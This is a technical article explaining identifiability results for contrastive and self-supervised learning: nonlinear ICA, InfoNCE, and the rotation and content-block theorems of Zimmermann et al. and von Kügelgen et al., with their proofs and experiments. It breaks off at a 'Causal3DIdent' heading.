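# Wieland Brendel's identifiability results for contrastive and self-supervised learning

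## Latent factors, identifiability and contrastive learning

Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning, which trains neural networks on unlabelled data using a training signal taken from the data itself. The network receives pairs of related observations, such as two crops of one photograph, and training pushes its outputs for the two members of a pair together and its outputs for unrelated observations apart. Networks trained this way are useful for many tasks they were not trained on, and in 2021 researchers had no settled explanation of why. One possible explanation is that the network recovers the hidden variables that produced the data, such as an object's position, its colour and the direction of the light. An identifiability result is a theorem that gives conditions under which this recovery must happen.

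Wieland Brendel, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Tübingen, co-authored two of these results in 2021 and had a larger role in the first. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma et al., ICML 2021) proved that all hidden factors can be recovered up to a rotation or reflection. Brendel initiated the project, derived the theory jointly with Roland Zimmermann and Steffen Schneider, and co-supervised the work with Matthias Bethge. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., NeurIPS 2021) proved that the group of factors left unchanged by image augmentations can be recovered. Brendel is the fourth of its seven authors. Julius von Kügelgen, Yash Sharma and Luigi Gresele share first authorship, and Bernhard Schölkopf, Michel Besserve and Francesco Locatello share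 senior authorship.

### Latent factors and the recovery map

For the ICML paper the team built 3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images whose hidden variables are known. A rendering program takes ten numbers and draws a teapot. Three numbers set its position, three its rotation, two the hues of the teapot and the ground, and two the position and hue of a spotlight. These ten numbers are the latent factors, written together as a vector $z$. The renderer is the mixing function $g$, and the image $x = g(z)$ has 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, about 150,000 values in all. The encoder $f$ is the network under training, and it maps the image to a short vector $f(x)$, the representation. (Von Kügelgen and colleagues swap the two letters, with $f$ for the mixing function and $g$ for the encoder.)

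Applying the renderer and then the encoder gives the recovery map $h = f \circ g$, which takes true factors to learned ones. Each theorem in the two papers specifies a class of maps to which $h$ must belong. The theorems can't guarantee the ideal, $h(z) = z$, because images don't determine the order of the factors or which direction along an axis is positive.

| Recovery | Form of the recovery map | The teapot images |
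|---|---|---|
| Up to permutation | $h(z)_i = \pm z_{\sigma(i)}$, where $\sigma$ reorders the factors; some results also allow rescaling | One output is the ground's hue and another the teapot's height, in unknown order and direction |
| Up to a rotation or reflection | $h(z) = Az$ with $A^\top A = I$ | Each output may blend hue and height, but two scenes lie as far apart as their true factors do |
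| Up to an affine map | $h(z) = Az + b$ with $A$ invertible | Outputs blend the factors and distort distances; a linear regression still gets each factor back |
| As a block | $\hat{c} = \varphi(c)$ for a group of factors $c$, with $\varphi$ invertible and possibly nonlinear | The outputs together determine, say, the teapot's position and rotation, in no readable form |

Permutations with sign flips are a special case of rotations and reflections, which are themselves a special case of affine maps. Block-identifiability is a different kind of guarantee. It allows $\varphi$ to be any invertible map, so it guarantees much less about the factors inside the group, but it also requires that the outputs depend on no factor outside the group. In the definition of von Kügelgen and colleagues, the learned block contains "all and only information about" the true one. How much recovery is enough depends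 on the use. A linear classifier trained on the representation can compensate for any affine map, but someone who wants to read off the hue by itself needs recovery up to permutation.

The idea behind all four, identifiability, is older than neural networks. In their review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) call a model identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. They illustrate this with a coin toss. The bias of an ordinary coin is identifiable because the long-run share of heads reveals it. Now suppose a computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and reports heads if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give 84% heads. This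 ambiguity is a property of the model, so neither more tosses nor a better estimation method can resolve it.

### Why single observations are not enough

Unlabelled images have the same trouble. Take two factors, height $z_1$ and hue $z_2$, and draw each independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

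Each new variable has mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A renderer that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from $u$ as the original renderer does from $z$. An encoder that outputs $u$ therefore fits the data as well as one that outputs $z$, even though each of its outputs mixes height and hue equally.

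Statisticians met this problem long ago in factor analysis, where the mixing is linear, and found that they could solve it if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Rotating such factors generally makes them dependent. For instance, two independent uniform factors fill a square, and the coordinates of a tilted square depend on each other. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to detect the rotation. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains that linear mixtures of independent non-Gaussian factors determine the mixing matrix up to permutation and scaling, and that this result fails if two of the factors are Gaussian.

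With a nonlinear mixing function the remedy fails. An encoder can stretch each factor until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The outputs then have the same independent distributions as the true factors and still mix them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace a more general construction to Darmois in 1952. For two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$v = P(X_2 < x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1),$$

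which is the rank of $x_2$ among all observations that share the same $x_1$. Whatever the value of $x_1$, these ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $v$ is independent of $x_1$. By the test of independence alone, $x_1$ then qualifies as a hidden factor, although it is simply one of the things observed. The same trick works if one begins with some arbitrary combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in place of $x_1$, so the candidates never run out. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, and showed how to construct whole families of them. Their journal version of 1999 is the one that later papers usually cite; Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, his annotated list of papers, summarises it as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique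 if the data has no temporal structure".

The wording leaves two routes to identifiability. One is to restrict the mixing function, which researchers still pursue. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that $g$ behaves locally like an orthogonal linear map, and even then several Gaussian factors remain ambiguous up to a rotation. Such restrictions can easily be too strong. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the matrix of derivatives of $g$ is exactly orthogonal everywhere, with as many observed variables as factors, then $g$ must be affine and the problem is no longer nonlinear. The other route is to observe something besides $x$.

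### Help from time and other auxiliary information

In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) gave the first rigorous identifiability proof for a general nonlinear mixture. They cut a time series into segments and trained a network to predict which segment each data point came from. They assumed that the factors are independent and that their distributions change between segments, for example in variance, while the mixing function stays fixed.

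In the proof, the log-density of an observation is the sum of two parts, one from the factors and one from the local stretching that $g$ causes. An ideal segment classifier has to compute differences of log-densities between segments, and the stretching part cancels because it is the same in every segment. This leaves a weighted sum of terms $q(z_i)$, one for each factor, where $q$ is a fixed function (a square, when the variance of a Gaussian changes) and only the weights vary with the segment. If the weights vary in enough different ways, the network's last hidden layer must equal the vector of $q(z_i)$ up to an invertible linear map, which ordinary linear ICA can remove.

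Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment number with any observed auxiliary variable $u$, such as the previous frame of a video or the sound that goes with an image. The factors must be independent of one another given $u$. The network learns to tell true pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled, and in the limit of infinite data it recovers each factor up to an invertible function of that factor alone. This result also assumes variability. For $n$ factors, there must be $2n+1$ values of $u$ whose effects on the factors' distributions differ enough to satisfy a linear independence condition, so the ten factors of 3DIdent require 21 values. They concede that this is their only assumption that is neither weak nor natural. If $u$ affects the factors too simply, as the past does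 in a Gaussian time series, a linear map remains undetermined.

A positive pair in contrastive learning fits this pattern, with the second observation taking the place of $u$. The 2021 papers added an analysis of the loss that practitioners were already using on images.

### The InfoNCE loss

That loss is InfoNCE. Each training example consists of an observation $x$, its partner $\tilde{x}$, and $M$ negative samples $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$ drawn at random from the dataset. The encoder's outputs are scaled to length 1, so the product $f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})$ is the cosine of the angle between two outputs and lies between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is

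$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right],$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that a classifier, choosing among the $M+1$ candidates on the basis of similarity, picks the true partner.

Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9, two negative samples have similarities 0.1 and $-0.2$, and the temperature is 0.5. The exponentials are $e^{1.8} \approx 6.05$, $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$. The true partner gets probability $6.05/7.94 \approx 0.76$, and the loss is $-\log 0.76 \approx 0.27$. If the partner's similarity were only 0.1, the loss would be about 0.94, close to the $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ that results from giving all three samples equal probability.

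Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss becomes when the number of negative samples grows without bound. After subtraction of $\log M$, it converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(\tilde{x})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big],$$

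with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$. The first term is smallest when the two members of every positive pair get identical outputs, which they call alignment. The second is smallest when the outputs cover the sphere evenly, which they call uniformity, provided that some encoder can achieve this. Alignment alone would be useless, since an encoder that sends every image to one point has it perfectly, and uniformity rules that encoder out. Wang and Isola also checked the picture by training a small network to place CIFAR-10 photographs on a circle. Contrastive training spread the images more evenly than either supervised training or random weights did, and kept positive pairs close together.

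The two terms can conflict. In a finite dataset, perfect alignment maps all augmented versions of an image to one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. The 2021 papers resolve this conflict differently. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that some factors never change within a pair, so an encoder that depends only on those factors can align pairs perfectly and still spread its outputs evenly. They interpret the second term as a reward for entropy, the spread of the outputs, and their content theorem follows from this. In the setting of Zimmermann and colleagues, every factor can change, so only a constant encoder would align pairs perfectly. The best encoder there balances the two terms, and they derive the rotation theorem by working out exactly where the balance lies.

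### Scoring recovery in experiments

The theorems describe ideal encoders, so the two papers use two scores to measure how close a trained encoder comes. The R² score is the share of the variation in the true factors that a regression can predict from the representation, from 0 for none to 1 for all. With linear regression, R² tests recovery up to an affine map, so a score of 1 does not confirm the stronger claim that $h$ is a rotation. With nonlinear regression, R² tests whether factors are recovered as a block. The score should then be high for the factors in the block and, if the other factors are independent of them, near zero for the rest. Both versions need a baseline. In the ten-factor simulations of Zimmermann and colleagues, the raw observations had a linear R² of 62% to 68% without any encoder, compared with 5% for the raw 3DIdent images.

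The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) tests recovery up to permutation. It is the highest average absolute correlation that can be obtained by pairing each true factor with a different output. The MCC and R² differ for the 45-degree rotation. Linear regression undoes the rotation, so R² is 1, but each output has an absolute correlation of only $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71.

The gap between R² and the MCC also appears in real encoders. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained an encoder on 3DIdent with no bounds on its outputs, R² was 96% and the MCC was 55%. Confining the outputs to a box, the shape of the true factor space, left R² almost unchanged and raised the MCC to 98%. In simulations that showed the same pattern, the team attributed the better alignment to the box's edges.

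## Recovering every latent factor up to a rotation

Theorem 2 of Zimmermann and colleagues gives conditions under which the balance between alignment and uniformity determines the recovery map up to a rotation or reflection:

- The factors form a vector $z$ with $N$ coordinates and length 1, and the dataset covers the unit sphere of such vectors uniformly.
- Given $z$, the partner's factors $\tilde{z}$ follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, $p(\tilde{z}\mid z) = C_p^{-1}e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde{z}}$, where $C_p$ makes the density integrate to 1.
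- The mixing function $g$ is differentiable and injective, so no two settings of the factors produce the same observation.
- The encoder $f$ is differentiable, maps to a sphere of the same dimension, and is flexible enough to reproduce the pair distribution.
- Training reaches the global minimum of the InfoNCE loss, with infinitely many negative samples.

If all of this holds, then $h(z) = rAz$, where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix and $r$ is the radius of the output sphere.

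The von Mises-Fisher distribution is the sphere's counterpart of an isotropic Gaussian. Its density depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it falls off equally fast in every direction. The partner is uniformly distributed over the sphere at concentration $\kappa = 0$ and stays close to $z$ at large $\kappa$. Rotating all factor vectors together changes neither this distribution nor the uniform one, so no method could determine the rotation from such data.

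### The proof

The first step turns the loss into a comparison of two distributions. Any encoder defines a model of where partners lie:

$$q_h(\tilde{z}\mid z) = \frac{e^{h(\tilde{z})^\top h(z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}, \qquad C_h(z) = \int e^{h(\tilde{z})^\top h(z)/\tau}\,d\tilde{z}.$$

The second term of the limiting loss contains an average of $e^{h(z^-)^\top h(z)/\tau}$ over negative samples. These come from the whole dataset, which is uniform, so the average equals $C_h(z)$ divided by the area $|\mathcal{Z}|$ of the sphere. The alignment term supplies the numerator of $q_h$, and the two terms combine into

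$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\big(\mathcal{L}(f) - \log M\big) + \log|\mathcal{Z}| = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{z}\mid z}\big[-\log q_h(\tilde{z}\mid z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between the true pair distribution $p$ and the model $q_h$. It is lowest only when $q_h = p$.

An encoder with $h(z) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\,z$ achieves this match, so every encoder at the global minimum must achieve it too. Now set $\tilde{z} = z$ in the equation $q_h = p$. Both exponents equal $\kappa$, because all outputs have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, and therefore $C_h(z) = C_p$. The constants cancel for all other pairs as well, which leaves

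$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde{z}) = \tau\kappa\, z^\top\tilde{z}.$$

The recovery map thus preserves every dot product up to a constant factor, and with it every angle. (The encoder can learn the required radius as a final rescaling. If the outputs have a fixed length of 1, the temperature has to equal $1/\kappa$.)

We still have to show that such a map is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by differentiating the last equation, but a shorter argument also works. We divide $h$ by its radius and let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the unit vectors along the axes. They are perpendicular, so $h(e_1), \dots, h(e_N)$ are perpendicular too, and we can use them as axes for the outputs. The coordinate of $h(z)$ along the $i$-th of them is $h(z)^\top h(e_i) = z^\top e_i = z_i$. So $h(z)$ has the same coordinates as $z$, on axes that differ by a rotation or reflection. This argument doesn't require $h$ to be differentiable.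 *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) also drops that assumption and proves that $h$ is orthogonal for almost all $z$.

The case $N = 2$, where $z$ is a point on a circle with angle $\theta$, shows how the loss excludes a distortion. Suppose an encoder outputs the angle $\theta + 0.3\sin\theta$, in radians. This map is smooth and invertible, so it loses no information, but it stretches the gap between 30° and 50° to about 24.6° and shrinks the gap between 200° and 220° to about 14.8°. Under the true pair distribution with $\kappa = 10$, the density 20° away from $z$ is 55% of its peak, wherever $z$ lies. Under the distorted encoder's model, it is 40% for the first gap and 72% for the second. No single pair distribution of the assumed form fits both gaps, so the cross-entropy stays above its minimum.

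This encoder also spreads its outputs unevenly, so on a circle uniformity alone would exclude it. Uniformity is not enough in higher dimensions. For example, if each circle of latitude on a globe is turned by an angle that depends on the latitude, the outputs still cover the globe evenly, but points at different latitudes are the wrong distances apart, and only the pair distribution rules this out.

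### Boxes, and distances that fix the axes

The teapot's position and hue vary independently within fixed ranges, so a box describes them more naturally than a sphere. Theorem 5 covers boxes and all other convex bodies. The factors must again be uniform, and the pair distribution now has the form $p(\tilde{z}\mid z) \propto e^{-\lambda\delta(z,\tilde{z})}$, where $\delta$ is a distance that comes from a norm, or a suitable increasing function of one. With the squared Euclidean distance, for example, partners follow a Gaussian cut off at the edges of the box. The loss must replace the dot product with $-\delta(f(x), f(\tilde{x}))$, using the same $\delta$, and the encoder's outputs must lie in the same body as the factors. Under these conditions, the recovery map is affine.

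The proof is the same as before up to the step showing that $h$ preserves distances. A distance-preserving map of a closed, bounded body into itself covers the whole body, and any such map between convex bodies extends to an affine map of the whole space by a theorem Mankiewicz published in 1972.

Theorem 6 narrows the result to permutations, sign flips and rescaling if $\delta$ is an $L^\alpha$ distance with $\alpha \ge 1$ and $\alpha \neq 2$. Among these distances, only the Euclidean distance ($\alpha = 2$) is unchanged by every rotation. The $L^1$ distance adds up the changes in the separate factors. The point $(1, 0)$ has $L^1$ distance 1 from the origin, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$, at distance about 1.41. A map that preserves $L^1$ distances therefore can't rotate by 45 degrees, and in general it can only reorder the axes or flip them. When $\alpha = 1$,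 each factor's change follows a Laplace distribution, with many small changes and a few large ones.

### Tests on data with known factors

Zimmermann and colleagues first tested the theorems on ten synthetic factors mixed by a random invertible neural network. When all distributional premises held, the linear R² was 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true factors. They then violated the premises by using normal or Laplace distributions for the partners, nonuniform factors, or unbounded spaces, and R² stayed between 98.1% and 99.9%. Several mismatched settings scored higher than the matched one, possibly because the matched setting used $\kappa = 1$, which in ten dimensions gives partners with an average cosine of only about 0.1.

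Recovery of individual factors was less robust. The MCC was at least 98.6% when either the encoder's outputs lay in a box or the loss used the right non-Euclidean distance. With neither, it fell to between 44% and 60%. The lowest score was slightly below the 47% for the raw observations.

The choice of distance also mattered on real video. KITTI Masks consists of pedestrian silhouettes from driving footage. Most factors change little from one frame to the next, and a few change a lot. With frames 0.05 seconds apart and unbounded outputs, the MCC was 77% for a loss that assumes Laplace-distributed changes and 58% for one that assumes normally distributed changes.

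For 3DIdent, the team rendered 250,000 images and trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. To pair each image with another, they sampled a second set of factors from a chosen distribution and took the rendered image whose factors were closest to that sample.

| How the partner arises | Encoder's output space | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal change in the factors, as the loss assumes | Box | 96.7% | 98.3% |
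| Laplace change, though the loss assumes normal | Box | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Normal change | Sphere | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| Cropping and colour distortion of the image | Sphere | 45.5% | 46.3% |

The first two rows support the theorems on images far more complex than the synthetic data. In the third row, the encoder has to fit a box onto a sphere, which always distorts distances, much as a flat map distorts the globe.

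Only the last row reproduces common practice, combining the standard InfoNCE loss and outputs on a sphere with the random crops and colour changes of SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning succeeds in many applications because it implicitly and approximately inverts the process that generated the data. With SimCLR's augmentations, however, the encoder recovered less than half of the variation in the factors, though still far more than can be recovered from raw pixels. They attribute the drop to a larger mismatch between the pair distributions. In the teapot images, for example, neither a crop nor a colour change turns the teapot, so its rotation is the same in both images of a pair. Some augmentations also convert the image to greyscale, which no setting of the renderer's hues can produce. The synthetic tests show robustness to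 pair distributions of the wrong shape, but there is no sign that this robustness extends to the pairs used in practice.

### The uniform marginal distribution

The proof assumes uniformly distributed factors so that it can replace the average over negative samples with an integral. To test how much this assumption matters, Zimmermann and colleagues gradually concentrated the factors around one point, both on a sphere and in a box. R² stayed high until the marginal distribution became more concentrated than the pair distribution, then dropped sharply. At that point, a random negative sample is typically as close to the observation as its true partner, so the encoder can't tell the two apart.

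Milder unevenness can be corrected. With infinitely many negatives, the best similarity score for a pair is $\log p(\tilde{z}\mid z) - \log p(\tilde{z})$, up to a term that depends only on $z$. If the dataset is uneven, the $\log p(\tilde{z})$ term distorts the distances. In *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2023) add a learned function of the second representation to the score. At the optimum, this function accounts for all the unevenness, and the rest of the score is a pure distance. They prove affine recovery for any marginal distribution on an open, connected space, which generalises Theorem 5. In a test with ten correlated, normally distributed factors, their version of InfoNCE reached an MCC above 99.8%.

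Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, remove the premise in a different way. They describe self-supervised learning as fitting the distribution of representations to an assumed model $P_\theta$. For a pair of representations $\hat{z}$ and $\hat{z}'$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat{z}, \hat{z}')\big] + H(\hat{z}, \hat{z}'),$$

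where the entropy $H$ plays the part of uniformity. Their identifiability theorem concerns time series. Suppose that the true factors at each moment equal some function of their past plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance, and that the model has the same form. Then the optimal encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map, whatever their marginal distribution. A second theorem covers von Mises-Fisher noise.

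The theorem instead requires the encoder to be invertible on the data and the predictions to cover the latent space. Mikulasch and Zenke expected the entropy term to produce both without further constraints. In their simulation, noisy two-dimensional dynamics moved a dot through swirled images. The encoder was not injective at initialization but was after training, and R² was 94%. The theorem concerns a different objective, so it does not fix the plain InfoNCE loss on a concentrated dataset. But together with the result of Matthes and colleagues, it suggests that the uniform marginal is a requirement of InfoNCE that other losses can avoid.

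### Pairs that cannot reach every region

The von Mises-Fisher density is positive everywhere, so a partner can land in any part of the sphere. Zaliaduonis and colleagues make this property a separate assumption, the diversity condition. For almost every $z$, any region that contains a positive share of the dataset must also have a positive probability of containing the partner. They argue that recovery up to a rotation requires this condition, and that most augmentations violate it because they leave some factors unchanged.

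To analyse the violation, they split the factors into a part $u$ that both members of a pair share and a part $v$ that varies. On a globe, $u$ could be the height above the equatorial plane, so partners always lie on the same circle of latitude. They prove that some distorted recovery map then has a strictly lower loss than every rotation. Their example multiplies $v$ by a number $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and rescales the result to length 1, which moves points towards the poles. Two partners at height 0.6, a quarter turn apart, have a dot product of 0.36, which rises to about 0.41 with $\lambda = 0.9$. Alignment improves in proportion to the distortion, while uniformity worsens only with its square, so a small enough distortion lowers the total loss. A more flexible encoder can't help, since the rotation is no longer the minimum.

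Zaliaduonis and colleagues also propose a corrected loss, which draws negative samples only from points that share $u$ with the original. Every rotation then minimises the loss if the temperature matches $\kappa$, but so do other maps. The twist of the globe described earlier is one, because it leaves all dot products within a circle of latitude unchanged and the corrected loss never compares points from different latitudes.

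Their experiments on a sphere with three coordinates show the size of these effects. They fixed the first coordinate within each pair and measured the linear R² for five mixing functions. The last column gives results for encoders they designed to invert the particular mixing function.

| Mixing function | Partners reach everywhere | One coordinate fixed | Fixed, corrected loss | Fixed, purpose-built encoder |
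|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | 100% | 6% | 63% | 99% |
| Linear | 100% | 5% | 65% | 99% |
| Invertible network | 100% | 13% | 60% | not available |
| Separately rotated patches | 99% | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Spiral | 100% | 72% | 62% | 100% |

The corrected loss recovered a good deal in four cases but never came close to full recovery. In the spiral case it scored lower than the ordinary loss, whose results there varied widely between runs. The corrected loss is also hard to use on real data, where $u$ is unknown. Further augmentations of the same image can replace the required negatives, but Zaliaduonis and colleagues regard the loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic. The purpose-built encoders did much better, though building one requires knowing the mixing function, which is unknown in practice. Their results still show that an encoder's architecture can supply information that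 the pairs lack.

A test on CIFAR-10 photographs was consistent with these results. A convolutional network, whose structure suits images, classified better than a plain network of similar size, and the gap widened when the team removed cropping from the augmentations. But the latent factors of CIFAR-10 are unknown, so the test measures how useful the learned representations are, not whether they recover the factors.

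The diversity condition concerns only which latent values a sample's partner can take. The von Mises-Fisher distribution also requires all factors to change by equal amounts on average. AnInfoNCE, a later variant of the loss, relaxes this restriction.

### The sphere, infinite data and perfect optimisation

Brendel has since criticised several of these premises. In *Position*, he, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) call the combination of a sphere and simple pair distributions "neither principled nor realistic", since it can't represent the heavy crops that are crucial in practice. Theorem 5 drops the sphere but still requires knowing the right distance. Brendel and his colleagues also consider it rather unrealistic to require that augmentations cover every degree of freedom in the data. They think the theory so far describes simplified versions of self-supervised methods, but they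 still defend its value because it makes such hidden assumptions explicit.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and unlimited negative samples, and the field has almost no finite-sample results. This did little harm with ten synthetic factors, where batches of 6,144 were enough for an R² above 99%. Nobody can directly check whether the same holds for photographs, which have an unknown and probably much larger number of factors. Reizinger and colleagues note that batch size matters in practice and that no theory accounts for its effect.

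Theorem 2 also does not describe encoders that stop short of the global minimum. The loss can level off very close to its lowest value while small remaining differences separate encoders of quite different quality. The proof does not include initialisation or training speed, which influence where an encoder ends up. The theorem also covers only the network's final output, whereas practitioners usually discard the last layers of the trained network, known as the projector, because earlier layers work better for other tasks.

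*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to supervised classification. Minimising the usual cross-entropy loss makes the recovery map linear if the factors of each class follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution around a class vector and these vectors are sufficiently numerous and spread out. This guarantee applies to the layer just before the final linear classifier. In simulations with 100 classes, the R² was 99.8% for five factors and 82.1% for twenty.

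## Separating what augmentation preserves from what it changes

The rotation theorem requires every factor to vary within positive pairs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead split the factors into two blocks, $z = (c, s)$. The content $c$ is identical in both members of every positive pair, while the style $s$ may differ, so an image $x = g(c, s)$ has a partner $\tilde{x} = g(c, \tilde{s})$. In each pair, a random subset of the style factors changes and the rest stay the same.

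Under this definition, the augmentations determine what counts as content. Hue, for example, is style if the training pipeline distorts colours and content if it doesn't. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise keeping this in mind in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging, where a colour that the augmentations alter might matter for a diagnosis.

The other premises are weaker than those of the rotation theorem. The factors need not be uniformly distributed, and they may depend on one another in any way; for example, an object's shape may influence its colour. The loss also does not have to match a particular pair distribution. The conclusion is weaker too. The theorem guarantees only block-identifiability for content, $\hat{c} = \varphi(c)$ with $\varphi$ invertible, and gives no guarantee about recovering style.

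### The content theorem

Theorem 4.4 is the main result. It concerns an encoder $f$ that outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content factors, and that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(f(x)).$$

The first term penalises misalignment, and the second rewards entropy, $H$. The theorem has four conditions:

- The mixing function $g$ is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth.
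- The factors have a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere on an open region without holes.
- Every style factor belongs to some subset that changes with positive probability. When a subset changes, the density of its new values is smooth, and it is positive in a neighbourhood of the old values.
- The encoder is smooth, and its number of outputs equals the true number of content factors.

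Every encoder that minimises the loss then block-identifies the content. The third condition is easy to satisfy in one respect, since arbitrarily small changes are enough. Unlike the diversity condition, it doesn't require partners to reach every region of the latent space.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues present the theorem as a justification for InfoNCE, but the two losses match only approximately. InfoNCE estimates entropy from a finite number of negative samples, and its temperature fixes the scale at which it measures crowding.

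### The proof

The uniform distribution on the unit cube has entropy 0, and every other distribution on the cube has less. The loss therefore can't fall below zero. To show that some encoder reaches zero, von Kügelgen and colleagues use the Darmois construction from nonlinear ICA. The first output is the rank of $c_1$ among all its values, the second is the rank of $c_2$ among scenes with the same $c_1$, and so on. These ranks are independent and uniform, so together they are uniform on the cube. They also agree within every pair because they depend only on content. Since this encoder has zero loss, every optimal encoder must be perfectly aligned and have uniform outputs.

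Suppose an optimal encoder's output depended on a style factor, such as the spotlight's hue. Then, near some scene, the output would rise or fall as the hue changed. Two versions of that scene, one with a slightly higher hue and one with a slightly lower hue, would give different outputs, and by continuity so would all sufficiently similar pairs of scenes. Under the third condition, such pairs occur with positive probability, even if other style factors always change along with the hue. The misalignment term would then be above zero, which contradicts optimality, so the output depends only on content.

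The remaining step is to show that this function loses no content. If it flattened the content space at some point, outputs would concentrate there and their density could not be uniform, so the function must be one-to-one around every point. Von Kügelgen and colleagues then cite a proposition from Zimmermann and colleagues about maps between spaces without holes to show that the function is invertible over the whole space.

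This last step needs one more condition than the proposition lists. On an open region, a map can be one-to-one near every point and still send different points to the same output. For example, $F(w) = \int_0^w e^{t^2}dt$ on the complex plane has a derivative that is never zero, but it takes the same value at many points. If the outputs of such a map are squeezed into the unit square, some density of two content factors makes them uniform. One remedy is to assume that content near the edge of its region always maps to outputs near the edge of the cube. Without this assumption, the proof still shows that the encoder ignores style and distinguishes any two sufficiently similar values of content.

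The objective cannot determine $\varphi$ any further. Deforming the unit square in a way that preserves areas keeps the outputs uniform and the pairs aligned, so the loss is the same for the deformed representation as for the original.

Two companion theorems use the same argument about style. Theorem 4.2 shows that a generative model with the right content-style structure recovers the content block if it reproduces the distribution of pairs exactly. Theorem 4.3 shows that aligning the first $n_c$ outputs of an invertible encoder is enough to recover the content block, without an entropy term.

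### A test with synthetic factors

In a first test, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated five content and five style factors from normal distributions and mixed them with a three-layer network. They trained an encoder with five outputs using InfoNCE, then used nonlinear regression to predict the true factors from its outputs. The scores below come from the corrected experiment, which followed a GitHub user's discovery of a bug in the code.

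| Chance that each style factor changes | Dependence within each block | Style depends on content | Content R² | Style R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder recovered the content in all four settings. Linear regression did almost as well, with scores of 0.97 to 1.00, although the theorem allows $\varphi$ to be nonlinear.

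Much of the style score of 0.80 is to be expected and does not indicate a failure. In that setting, the average style is a linear function of the content, so a regression on a representation that contains only content can still predict part of the style. A regression on the true content factors would show how much of the 0.80 arises in this way.

The 0.37 in the third row has a different cause. Content and style are independent there, so the encoder must have picked up some style directly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain that dependence among the content factors lowers their effective dimension. Three outputs were enough for a content score close to 1, which left the other two available to encode style. An exact minimiser of the theorem's loss would not encode style, since five correlated factors can still fill a five-dimensional cube. The result is compatible with the theorem, but it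 shows that an encoder trained with InfoNCE can fall short of that minimiser even when the data meet the theorem's conditions.

The number of encoder outputs matters for the same reason. If there are too few, the encoder can't represent all the content and learns a lower-dimensional mixture of it. The encoder adds style to raise the entropy when there are too many outputs for content alone to fill. In practice, nobody knows the right number for photographs.

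### Causal3DIdent

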